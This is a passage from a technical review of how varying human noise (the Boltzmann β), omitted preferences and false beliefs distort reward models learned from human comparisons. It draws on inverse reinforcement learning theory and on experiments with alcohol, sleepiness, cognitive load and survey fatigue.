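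For example, fresh raters with β = 2 might assign a reward 1 higher to a true answer than to a false one, and 1 higher to a well-formatted answer than to a plain one. They pick the better answer 88% of the time in both comparisons. When tired, they check facts poorly but notice formatting as well as before, so they pick the true answer only 62% of the time but still pick the well-formatted one 88% of the time. If the learner keeps β at 2, it infers that tired people value truth at 0.25 and formatting at 1. An assistant trained on this reward would give tired users a well-formatted false answer rather than a plain true one, even though the raters may care about truth as much as before and only be worse at recognising it.

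A single β for tired raters would not fit this pattern either, but the proportionality checks could reveal the failure. A reward model that takes z as an input fits the pattern perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of a problem.

A model with entirely separate rewards for tired raters can also treat chance results as preferences. Suppose tired raters with β = 0.5 answer 20 times on each of many pairs with a reward gap of 1. On about 9% of the pairs, most of the 20 answers will favour the worse option by chance. The model with separate rewards fits these as reversals of preference, whereas a model with shared rewards can also use the fresh raters' answers. One compromise is to let the rater's condition change only a few named weights, such as the weight on length.

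### Repeating comparisons

Showing raters the same comparison twice helps to distinguish noise from an omitted feature. If a rater picks one option with probability q each time, and the two answers are independent, the chance that they match is

q² + (1 − q)²

Test–retest agreement is 50% when q is 50% and rises as q moves toward 0 or 100%, so a rater who reliably contradicts the reward model will have higher agreement than one who is guessing.

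| Source of the 61% accuracy | Picks the more complete answer | Test–retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature, tone agrees | 95% | 91% |
| Omitted feature, tone conflicts | 27% | 61% |
| Omitted feature, all pairs | 61% | 76% |
| Noise alone, all pairs | 61% | 52% |

The average agreement exceeds the noise-only figure by twice the variance of q across pairs, which is 23 percentage points in the example. With 100 repeated comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a small retest would distinguish the two cases.

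A stricter version of the test uses only the direction of each modelled gap. If β is positive and the reward model ranks every pair correctly, the rater chooses the higher-ranked option with probability q of at least 50%. Agreement on each pair, q² + (1 − q)², is then no larger than accuracy, q, so average agreement can't exceed average accuracy, however much the noise varies between pairs. Agreement of 76% with accuracy of 61% therefore means that the rater favours the option the model ranks lower on some pairs. But agreement below accuracy doesn't show that the model ranks every pair correctly. On the day shift's programming questions, agreement is 65% and accuracy is 69%, so the stricter test doesn't detect the omitted feature, although 65% is above the 57% that noise alone would give.

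Retests would also have exposed the false effect of night work. The fitted β is lower on the night shift, but retest agreement is higher, at 76% compared with 65%. If both shifts judged the health questions and night work really halved β, agreement would fall from 76% to 62%.

The most fragile assumption behind these figures is that raters don't remember their first answers. If they remembered and repeated about half of them, noise alone would also produce 76% agreement. Longer delays and many intervening comparisons reduce this risk. The rater also has to be in the same condition both times, since otherwise a change in β or in preferences would affect the result. The second presentation should swap the order of the options, because a habit of picking the first one would otherwise raise agreement. The 52% figure applies to pairs with the same modelled gap. If the gaps vary, the analyst has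 to calculate the expected agreement for each pair, because easy pairs have high agreement anyway.

### False beliefs

High test–retest agreement shows that something stable leads the rater to contradict the reward model, but the cause may be a false belief rather than a preference. For example, a rater may believe that a wrong drug dosage is right and choose the answer containing it every time. If such beliefs add 2 to the perceived gap on half of the pairs and subtract 2 on the other half, as tone did, they produce the same choice probabilities and test–retest agreement as tone.

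The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If raters care about tone, the reward model should include it, but if they are wrong about the dosage, rewarding the wrong dosage would teach the assistant their mistake. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to show raters the correct dosage and repeat the comparison. Only mistaken raters should then switch. A condition can also affect beliefs without affecting noise. For example, a tired rater who stops looking things up may accept the more fluent answer every time, which lowers accuracy but not agreement.

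In tasks with physical movement, people's false beliefs are often about what an action will do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumes they understand the physics could infer that they wanted to land closer to the middle.

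Limited foresight has a similar effect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond their horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth at least almost as much as the distant one. In simulations, wrongly assuming a Boltzmann model with β = 10 harmed reward inference far more than differences between biases did when the learner knew the person's bias.

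### Can behaviour alone separate reward from irrationality?

Noise, omitted preferences and false beliefs can all explain the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data would settle which explanation is right. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so a Boltzmann rule with coefficient β(z) is one of many possible planners. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

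"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Together with an earlier result on corrupted rewards, this implies that a learner that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

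The usual response to such theorems is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running any planner on its reward function yields the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
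- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing whatever the person does
- a perfectly anti-rational planner, with a penalty for doing whatever the person does

A sensible planner-reward pair has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, so its description is probably longer. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any sensible pair gives the same behaviour with a description of almost the same length. Boltzmann models that allow a negative β have the same ambiguity.

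The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, one of which is that people disagree about what counts as irrational. The formal results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could describe the sensible pair in a single character.

Their poker example shows how different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same action. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his manner, that he has the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but she is rational in both cases given what she believes.

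Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, we could learn about Alice's reward by watching her in other games, such as one where she knows Bob's hand, but only because we already make many assumptions about how people think. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions help define a person's reward and can't come from behaviour alone. People often agree about when others are being irrational, which the two researchers take as a sign that people share such assumptions. They hope that a small set of these assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

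The models in the previous sections rely on several assumptions. They keep β positive, which means that people tend toward what they want, and they keep the reward independent of z, which means that tiredness affects execution but not values. A designer could also assume that a rater who rereads an earlier answer and calls it a mistake is usually right. Joint estimation can therefore still be useful despite the theorem, but a good fit to the choices can't justify the assumptions that made the estimation possible.

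### How much reward error a wrong model causes

No model of the rater will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They consider a learner that fits reward parameters θ to demonstrations by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

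The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, a person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a squared error in θ of more than half its largest possible value. The proof constructs such behaviour by departing from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data. In one illustration, a person follows the Boltzmann model unless θ is close to zero, in which case a single tiny range of actions becomes a billion times more likely. If the only action in the data comes from that range, the learner can be badly wrong about θ. Hong and colleagues regard this as too contrived to arise in practice.

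The optimistic theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the log-probability of each action curves downward in θ by at least a fixed amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

so a better model of the person gives a tighter bound. For false beliefs about what actions do, the divergence is in turn at most a constant times the largest error in the believed transition probabilities. The constant can be large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (the weight on a reward one step later), it is 1,000. In their simulations, and in tests with a model of the ten Lunar Lander players, smaller errors in the assumed behaviour did go with smaller errors in the reward.

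Hong and colleagues don't discuss a varying β, but their framework allows one. Each comparison can be treated as a state with two actions, and the gap between true and assumed behaviour can vary by state. The optimistic theorem is harder to apply because its assumption, as stated, requires every choice to carry information about all the reward parameters. One comparison constrains only one combination of parameters, so the assumption fails when there are two or more parameters, although a weaker version that averages over comparisons might hold. The error measure also counts a harmless change in the unit of reward as an error.

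Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by asking whether the learned reward ranks policies (complete ways of behaving) in the same order as the true reward. They prove that a wrong β, which they call the temperature parameter, is the only error in the model of the person that still lets a learner using the Boltzmann model get the right order. β may depend on the true reward function, but for a given reward it must be the same in every state. In the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they explain that a wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant.

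The theorem assumes unlimited data, and noisier choices still make learning worse when data is limited. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated comparisons at different temperatures in a small grid world and found that their method for repairing reward functions still worked when the temperature rose by 10% but did worse when it doubled.

This guarantee does not cover a coefficient that varies between comparisons. Suppose a task has two separate decisions. In the first, the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and people have β = 0.5. In the second, it is worth 0.8 more, and people have β = 2. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 0.5 and 1.6. If only one decision can go right, getting the first right is worth more, but the learned reward favours the second.

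The learned reward still gives the right choice in both decisions when both are possible. This follows from another theorem in the 2022 paper, under which the Boltzmann model recovers the best policies whenever people take the best action in each state more often than any other but sometimes take each of the others. This condition holds even if β varies from state to state, as long as it is positive. But the guarantee covers only choices the learner has observed. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, the learner got both observed comparisons right but the unobserved one wrong.

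*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures such errors with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in exactly opposite ways. If neither decision affects what happens next, the distance in the two-decision example is about 0.29. When β differs by a factor of four between the decisions, the distance is at most about 0.32 for any pair of gaps. Variation in β can therefore cause a substantial error in the inferred reward, but limiting the variation limits the error.

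Other errors have no such limit. Skalse and Abate prove that for the Boltzmann model, and for any other continuous model of behaviour, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can produce almost the largest possible distance between rewards. One reason is that rewards with tiny gaps in opposite directions lead to almost identical choices. A low β makes this worse by bringing all choice probabilities closer to 50%. If a habit of picking the first option adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the worse one, it reverses the majority on pairs with a reward gap below 0.05 at β = 2, but below 0.2 at β = 0.5. Tired raters' answers are therefore more vulnerable to small biases, even if tiredness doesn't make the biases stronger.

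The papers reach different results about false beliefs because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues bound the reward error by the size of the false belief, while Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small mistakes about what actions do can lead to a large distance between the inferred and true rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single best reward, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with large terms that cancel out only if the assumed effects of actions are exactly right. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward stays in the set. So Hong and colleagues' bound is more plausible for a reward with a few well-chosen parameters, such as the position of a landing pad, than for a large neural network. But a reward with few parameters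 is more likely to leave out something the rater cares about.

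## Laboratory experiments that change the chooser's condition

Experiments can partly determine whether alcohol or tiredness lowers β, shifts preferences or does both. Economists and psychologists have given people alcohol, tested them at times when they would rather be asleep, and made them memorise numbers while choosing. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure consistency in different ways.

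### Fitted coefficients and revealed-preference violations

One approach fits β together with a reward function, as in the earlier sections. For gambles, the reward function usually includes a parameter for risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff. If the assumed reward function is wrong, the fitted β is wrong too.

Economists can also look for contradictions in people's choices without assuming a particular reward function. They give people a budget to spend at various prices. If a woman buys bundle A when she could have afforded B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much. If she later buys B when A would have cost less, she contradicts herself. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of several bundles. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice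 behavior* gives the formal version, along with Afriat's theorem, under which a person's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits all of them exactly.

In the usual laboratory task, a person divides tokens between two accounts, X and Y. The computer then picks an account at random, with equal chances, and pays out only the tokens in that one. Suppose that in one round she can put up to 100 tokens in X, or up to 50 in Y, or any mixture on the line between them. She puts 20 in X and 40 in Y, although 40 in X and 20 in Y would have left a fifth of her budget unspent. In a later round the limits are 50 for X and 100 for Y, and she contradicts her first choice by putting 40 in X and 20 in Y, although her earlier allocation would have left a fifth unspent.

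*Economic rationality under cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2017) describes several indices of how serious such contradictions are. The most common is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), the fraction to which every budget must be shrunk to remove all the contradictions. It is 1 for perfectly consistent choices and 0.8 in this example. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of choices that fit a single utility function, here one out of two. The money pump index is the share of her spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the contradiction, here 20%.

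Raters who compare texts don't face prices, but they can still contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three texts have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a Boltzmann rater produces such a cycle about 3% of the time at β = 2 and 21% at β = 0.5, compared with 25% for random choice. Researchers can therefore detect extra noise by counting cycles, without fitting a reward function.

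A β fitted to sober rewards and a count of contradictory choices can disagree when a rater follows a different but consistent preference. Suppose a sober rater has β = 2 and every pair has a reward gap of 1. When drunk, she reverses her preference on a quarter of the pairs but chooses just as reliably. She then picks the option with the higher sober reward 69% of the time, and her fitted β falls to 0.8. If her new preferences form a consistent ranking, the count of contradictions need not rise.

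A person can also make many small errors and still look almost perfectly rational, because the CCEI depends on the cost of the contradictions and not on how many there are. If the woman in the token example had put 32 in one account and 34 in the other, again favouring the more expensive account both times, her index would be 0.98.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Someone who always puts everything in Y satisfies GARP, even though she could double her possible prize by choosing X when Y costs twice as much. Economists call this a violation of payoff dominance, because another choice offers the same odds of a larger prize. A rater who always picks the longer answer would likewise produce no cycles.

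### Alcohol

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, measured the blood alcohol of customers at a bar and studied their choices. According to *An economist walks into a bar* (Nathan E. Science, 2014), 317 people took part, choosing between combinations of sliders and dumplings or between cash lotteries. People well above the legal limit for driving violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and the independence axiom about as often as sober people. The independence axiom requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery.

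In another experiment on risk, Burghart and colleagues found that men's preferences did not vary with blood alcohol. Women were more risk-averse than men at low levels but became more tolerant of risk as the level rose, and the estimates predict that the sexes would have the same preferences at nearly twice the driving limit. Alcohol was thus associated with a change in women's preferences, although the earlier experiments found no associated loss of consistency. A model that held women's preferences fixed would probably have attributed part of this change to a lower β.

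However, the customers chose how much to drink. People who become erratic after two drinks may stop there, in which case the heavy drinkers in the sample would be unusually steady.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by controlling who drinks. *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making* (Bregu, Deck and colleagues, 2016) found that alcohol made people more cooperative in strategic games and more generous when dividing money, but had little effect on tasks they did alone. The exception was anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a judgement. Like other biases, anchoring shifts judgements in a particular direction, so a lower β, which makes choices more random, would describe it poorly.

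Tests of cycles in preference support the same conclusion. In experiments that tested the same people drunk and sober, alcohol had no major effect on whether their preferences formed cycles, although it changed how a minority perceived or chose between similar lotteries. *Acute alcohol effects on risky sexual decision making* (Hatz, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, 2020) examined choices other than gambles and found that nearly all participants traded off an option's good and bad features, whether or not they had drunk alcohol. However, this is evidence about how people combine features, and they could use the same strategy but make more errors after drinking.

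The evidence on risk preferences is less consistent. *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* reports no change in men's risk aversion and some evidence that women's increased, the opposite of what Burghart and colleagues found. In a field experiment, Cortés Aguilar, Espín and colleagues found that people with more alcohol in their blood took fewer risks (*The separate effects of self‐estimated and actual alcohol intoxication on risk‐taking*, 2012). Differences in dose, setting and participant selection could contribute to the disagreement. Noise could too, because its apparent effect on risk preference depends on the options people face.

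Alcohol might also make people care less about money, and a rater who cares proportionally less about everything makes the same choices as one with a lower β. *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* partially checks for this by asking how much people would pay for a handheld game. Measured blood alcohol had no detectable effect on that amount (estimated coefficient −0.33, standard error 1.03). This check would show whether money had lost value relative to the game, but not whether both had lost value equally, because then the amount people would pay would stay the same.

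McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober (2021), in *A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication*, propose a choice model with separate parameters for alcohol impairment. When these parameters are set to their sober values, the model reduces to a random-utility model with normally distributed errors, so researchers can test whether the extra parameters improve the fit.

### How noise can look like a change in risk preference

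To measure risk aversion, experimenters often offer people a gamble alongside a list of sure payments and count how often they choose the sure payment. Noise in their choices can raise or lower this count even if their preferences stay the same.

| Sure payments offered | Chooses the sure payment, β = 2 | Chooses the sure payment, β = 0.5 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4, $5, $6, $7, $9 | 20% | 31% | More cautious |
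| $7, $9, $10, $11, $12 | 80% | 69% | Less cautious |

Most of the payments in the top row are worth less to her than the gamble, so she errs mostly by taking sure payments she should have refused. In the bottom row, she errs mostly by refusing payments she should have taken. A list with payments spaced symmetrically around $8 would remove the effect for her but not for someone who values the gamble at $6.

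In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016), Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström tested the claim that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk-averse. They varied the choice items so that random errors would bias measured risk aversion in different directions. In the same group of people, the correlation between ability and risk aversion was negative with some sets of items and positive with others. This suggests that people with lower ability make noisier choices, but not necessarily more cautious ones.

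In *Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity*, 100 people chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. Those with more alcohol in their blood chose the unknown odds more often (p = 0.03). But sober people usually prefer known odds, so noisier choices would also produce this result. The experiment would show that drinkers had come to prefer unknown odds only if clearly more than half of them chose those odds.

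Experimenters can better distinguish changes in β from changes in risk aversion by using items on both sides of each person's point of indifference, then fitting both parameters together. Unlike a change in noise, a change in risk aversion moves the point of indifference.

### Sleepiness

In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) used a questionnaire to find people who are most alert in the morning or at night. They randomly assigned them to sessions at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. and did not let anyone switch. Of the 202 participants, 114 came at a time that suited them and 88 at one that did not. The mismatched group reported feeling sleepier. Everyone then divided tokens between two accounts on 50 different budget lines.

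The two groups were about equally consistent. The CCEI was above 0.9 for 78% of matched participants and 83% of mismatched ones, and the distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.78). But the mismatched group took more risks. Castillo and colleagues estimated each person's certainty equivalents, the sure payments the person likes as much as particular gambles. As a share of the gambles' average payoffs, these were 4.4 percentage points higher in the mismatched group. Castillo and colleagues conclude that sleepiness changed people's preferences without making their choices less rational.

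Noise could also explain part of this result. The safest choice in this task is to put equal numbers of tokens in both accounts, so a cautious person who makes random errors will choose riskier allocations than she intended. These errors need not lower her average earnings. On a budget line that allows 100 tokens in X or 50 in Y, the safe choice pays 33 tokens, while a point chosen at random pays 37.5 on average. The mismatched group's expected earnings were higher, but not significantly.

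Castillo and colleagues reply that more noise would have produced more contradictions. The strength of this reply depends on how easily their tests would detect added noise. The interquartile range of allocations was 8.5 percentage points of the budget wider in the mismatched group than in the matched group. A person who aims for the safe allocation might put four percentage points too much of her budget into the more expensive account. If she did this on two budget lines with opposite 2:1 prices, her CCEI would still be 0.94. Errors of this size could be hard to detect when about a fifth of participants already score 0.9 or less.

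Payoff dominance is another test of the noise explanation. Mismatched participants violated it slightly less often than the other group, which counts against that explanation, but both groups violated it about a third of the time. Someone choosing points at random on a line where one account is twice as expensive as the other would also violate it a third of the time, so more noise could hardly have raised the rate.

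When Castillo and colleagues kept only participants with a CCEI close to 1, the mismatched group still took more risks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the smaller sample. A real change in preference seems the more likely explanation, although the data don't rule out a modest fall in β. The experiment tested only mild sleepiness. Among studies that kept people awake all night, some found more risk-taking, some less and some no change.

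### Mental load and time pressure

In May 2017, Drichoutis and Nayga gave 178 students in Athens a number to remember before each choice. The number had eight digits for the 87 students in the high-load group and one digit for the 91 in the low-load group. Each student made 60 allocations between two accounts, one per budget line, with no time limit. Using 60 budget lines makes it hard to appear consistent by luck. In simulations of random choice, 66% of choosers reached a critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) of 0.95 with ten lines, compared with 0.004% with 60.

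The load impaired performance on reasoning tasks but had no detectable effect on any of the consistency indices, on risk preferences, or on the rate at which students chose dominated allocations. Drichoutis and Nayga calculate that their sample gave an 80% chance of detecting even small differences in the indices, so the result is good evidence that this load did not greatly change consistency in this task.

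This is weaker evidence about load in general, because dividing the tokens apparently needed little working memory. Students in the high-load group recalled all eight digits 37% of the time after an allocation, about the same as the 34% after clicking a button, but only 9% of the time after a multiplication problem. The comparison is imperfect because they had 60 rounds of practice with the allocations and only five with each of the other tasks.

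Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, reached the opposite conclusion about noise. They found that cognitive load mainly reduced consistency and changed preferences little, in separate experiments on gambles, on smaller payments now against larger ones later, and on strategic games. Each participant made choices under different levels of load while doing an n-back task, in which a person monitors a sequence of items and reports when one matches the item n steps earlier. They estimated preferences and consistency together with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each person separate parameters but uses group data to make the estimates more stable.

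These findings are compatible, because an n-back task needs continual attention, whereas a student remembering a number can pause rehearsing it to make a choice. A fitted coefficient also uses information from every choice, while small errors hardly affect the CCEI. Finally, comparing people with themselves removes differences between individuals, which makes a fall in consistency easier to detect.

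A low fitted rationality coefficient, β, can reflect a preference that the model omits rather than noise in people's choices. Suppose that under cognitive load some people ignore the probabilities and always choose the gamble with the largest prize. A model that assumes they weigh prizes by probability would give them a lower β. Repeating some gambles under the same load, however, would show that their choices were stable.

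Drichoutis and Nayga cite several earlier experiments in which cognitive load increased risk aversion, and others that found a decrease or no effect. As with alcohol, one cannot interpret the direction of these effects without knowing which options people faced.

Time pressure differs from the other kinds of load because it limits how much evidence a person can collect. In the drift-diffusion model, this lowers the threshold b and so lowers β. A short deadline could also make people look at fewer features, such as the prizes but not the probabilities, which would change what their choices favour. An effect of time pressure is therefore poor evidence about what distraction does, and vice versa. Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2021), in *On the consistency of cognitive load*, compared time pressure, memorising numbers, recalling visual patterns and recalling sounds in the same participants. According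 to Drichoutis and Nayga, a 2017 version of this work found that memorising numbers and recalling sounds were the most reliable ways to create load.

### From gambles to judgements of text and robot behaviour

Someone comparing two long answers has to remember claims from the first while reading the second. This is probably more like multiplication than like dividing tokens, so consistency could fall more than it did in Drichoutis and Nayga's experiment. Preferences could also change in a different way. Greater tolerance for risk has no obvious counterpart when a rater checks whether a medical answer is correct, but a tired rater might start to favour short or fluent answers.

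Demonstrating a task for a robot also requires physical skill, so a drunk person may know where the robot arm should go and still move it badly. Castillo and colleagues argued that clumsiness with the computer mouse did not explain their results, because sleepy participants were not more likely to choose the extreme ends of the budget line. A Boltzmann model of demonstrations would need to separate errors in deciding what to do from errors in doing it.

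Participants in these experiments also had a reason to concentrate, because their choices could determine what they received. Raters usually judge answers for other people and may be paid the same however carefully they choose. A tired person might make an extra effort to win a larger prize but not to judge an answer for someone else, so the laboratory results may understate the effect of tiredness on annotation.

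None of these experiments tests illness or estimates the ratio of β between conditions for judgements of text. Researchers could measure that ratio by randomly assigning raters to rested or tired sessions, using the same pairs in both and repeating some pairs within a session.

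## Records of repeated choices in surveys and annotation work

In a choice survey, as in annotation work, each person makes many similar choices in a row. The choices are between hypothetical options, such as a cheap, slow train and an expensive, fast one. Economists analyse the answers with the same Boltzmann model to estimate how much people value time, comfort or safety, and they call the rationality coefficient β the "scale". Researchers test whether β changes with the number of questions a person has already answered, rather than making people tired or drunk as in the laboratory experiments. Any change could reflect fatigue, boredom or practice.

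### Testing for a change in β

In these models, an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features. If the fitted weights are −0.20 per guilder of fare and −0.04 per minute of travel, a minute is worth 0.2 guilders. If β halves during the survey, both fitted weights halve and the value of a minute stays the same, so a change in that value would need another explanation.

Swait and Louviere turned this proportionality argument into a statistical test in 1993. It uses the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed choices, so a higher value means a better fit. With G groups of answers and K features, the test works as follows:

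1. Fit a separate model to each group. If only β differs, a plot of one group's weights against another's should give a straight line through zero, and its slope is the ratio of the coefficients.
2. Fit a restricted model to all the answers, in which the groups share one set of weights but each has its own β. The separate models always fit at least as well, because they have (G − 1)(K − 1) more parameters. If the restricted model is correct, twice the difference in log-likelihood averages about that number. A much larger value means that the weights are not proportional, and the test stops there.
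3. If the restricted model passes, compare it with a model in which β is also the same for every group. Twice the difference should now average G − 1, and a much larger value means that β differs between groups.

In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) made these comparisons on several surveys, treating each question's position in the sequence as a group. In one survey, drivers in Atlanta answered eight questions about whether they would use free lanes, pay a toll or share a car. The survey had three samples of drivers, and the model had five weights.

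| Sample | Separate weights for each question (28 expected by chance) | Separate β for each question (7 expected by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,563 drivers | 33.2 (p = 0.23) | 2.6 (p = 0.92) |
| 1,146 drivers | 64.4 (p < 0.01) | 14.2 (p = 0.05) |
| 1,110 drivers | 59.4 (p < 0.01) | 24.2 (p < 0.01) |

In the first sample, neither the weights nor β changed detectably. In the third, the fitted β was 23% higher on the eighth question than on the first, which looks like an effect of practice, but the rise in β describes only part of the change. That sample failed the proportionality test, and even after correcting for β, drivers became more sensitive to tolls and travel time and less sensitive to having to find extra passengers. The p-values are approximate because the test treats repeated answers from one person as independent.

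### Fatigue and practice over successive questions

Much of the concern about fatigue in surveys comes from a single study of Dutch train travellers. Bradley and Daly presented it at a 1992 conference as *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* and published a journal version in 1994, *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*. The 234 travellers made 2,929 choices between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. The first question had an obviously better option, so Bradley and Daly measured β relative to its value on the second. β had fallen to 0.63 of that value by the tenth question and to 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards. A person who picked the better of two services 88% of the time on the second question would pick it 62% of the time by the end.

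The way the survey chose its questions may have exaggerated this fall. Each person compared pairs of options until the software could infer a full ranking of all nine. Nine options form 36 pairs, but people answered only about 13 questions on average, so the software must have skipped many pairs whose order it could already infer. The pairs shown late in the survey were probably between options that the person valued about equally. A model with one set of weights for all 234 people can't represent which options each person valued about equally, so their late choices would look noisy even if they were fully alert. Hess and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people got bored because the same options kept reappearing.

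The fall in β hardly affected the estimated preferences. Bradley and Daly's weights imply that a minute was worth about 0.19 guilders whether or not β could vary. The estimates changed more in their other case study, in which about 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine cards describing bus services. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best of nine cards, then of the best of the remaining eight, and so on. In all three experiments, β fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 of its initial value by the eighth choice. In one of them, avoiding a change of bus was worth about as much as a 20% shorter journey when the model held β constant, and 2.3 times as much when β could vary.

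The difference probably arises because the late choices in a ranking are always between the options the person likes least. Ignoring the fall in β then distorts the inferred rewards, as with the tired and alert raters who saw different pairs. Bradley and Daly also simulated rankings with constant noise and found no fall in β, so their method did not create the fall in the real rankings. But separate weights for each rank fitted significantly better still, so people also weighed the features differently as they moved down the ranking.

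Later studies of survey fatigue have conflicting results. In their review, Hess and colleagues report that Savage and Waldman (2008) found that answer quality declined over the survey for people who answered online but not for those who answered by post. Several other studies in the review found that β rises at first and then falls. The decline began after six questions in one study and after nine in another. In a survey with 16 questions, people answered the last one most reliably.

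Hess and colleagues analysed five surveys from the United Kingdom, Denmark, Australia and the United States, with between eight and 16 questions each. Each person saw the questions in random order, so harder questions could not cluster at the end, as they may have in many earlier studies. They found no clear downward trend in β in any survey, and some signs that people improved with practice. Letting β vary made little difference to the estimated preferences. For Danish commuters, for example, the estimated value of an hour's travel time changed from 55.5 to 53.4 kroner.

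They also report that separate weights for each question fitted significantly better in most samples, which would mean that preferences changed during the survey. This overstates the evidence for some of the longer surveys, because the tables count parameters as if there were only eight questions. Commuters in Sydney answered 16 questions, so by the formula in *Not bored yet* the separate models have 90 more parameters than the restricted one, not 34. The test statistic for these commuters is 82, which is less than the average of 90 expected by chance alone. This problem does not affect the evidence for changing preferences in the Atlanta and Danish surveys.

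One of the Danish samples shows that a high β can be a sign of inattention. Among 1,725 non-commuters, β fell to about a third of its initial value after the first question and then partly recovered. Hess and colleagues traced this to a habit of choosing the option on the left, which was very strong on the first question. The model included a constant for the left option, so it predicted these choices well and assigned them a high β. But people paid so little attention to travel time on that question that the weight on travel time was not statistically significant. Without the constant, the habit would have looked like noise and lowered β.

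These results give only limited reassurance about annotation. Choosing between two routes requires little reading, and a survey with 16 such questions is much shorter than a working day. β did eventually fall in the longest experiment in the review, which had 96 questions.

### Can variation in β be separated from variation in preferences?

The tests so far compare groups that the analyst can observe, such as answers to the second question and answers to the tenth. Some economists have also tried to estimate how β varies between people without observing anything that explains the differences. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed a model in which each person's β and preferences are both randomly drawn. They were responding to the claim that much of the apparent variation in preferences is really variation in how randomly people choose.

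In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that these models can't separate differences in β from differences in how much people care about each attribute. Suppose that people with a large weight on travel time also tend to have a large weight on cost. They may have a high β, which multiplies both weights, or people who care about saving time may also tend to care about saving money. We can estimate from their choices how the weights vary together, but we can't tell which explanation is right.

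Adding a random β can make a model fit much better even if β doesn't vary, because it can make the distribution of preferences more flexible. Hess and Rose show this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in a Danish survey about travel time and cost. They started with a common model in which preferences follow a normal distribution. Adding a random β with a lognormal distribution raised the log-likelihood by 296 for a single extra parameter. But multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one gives a more flexible shape, so the improvement could have come from the shape alone.

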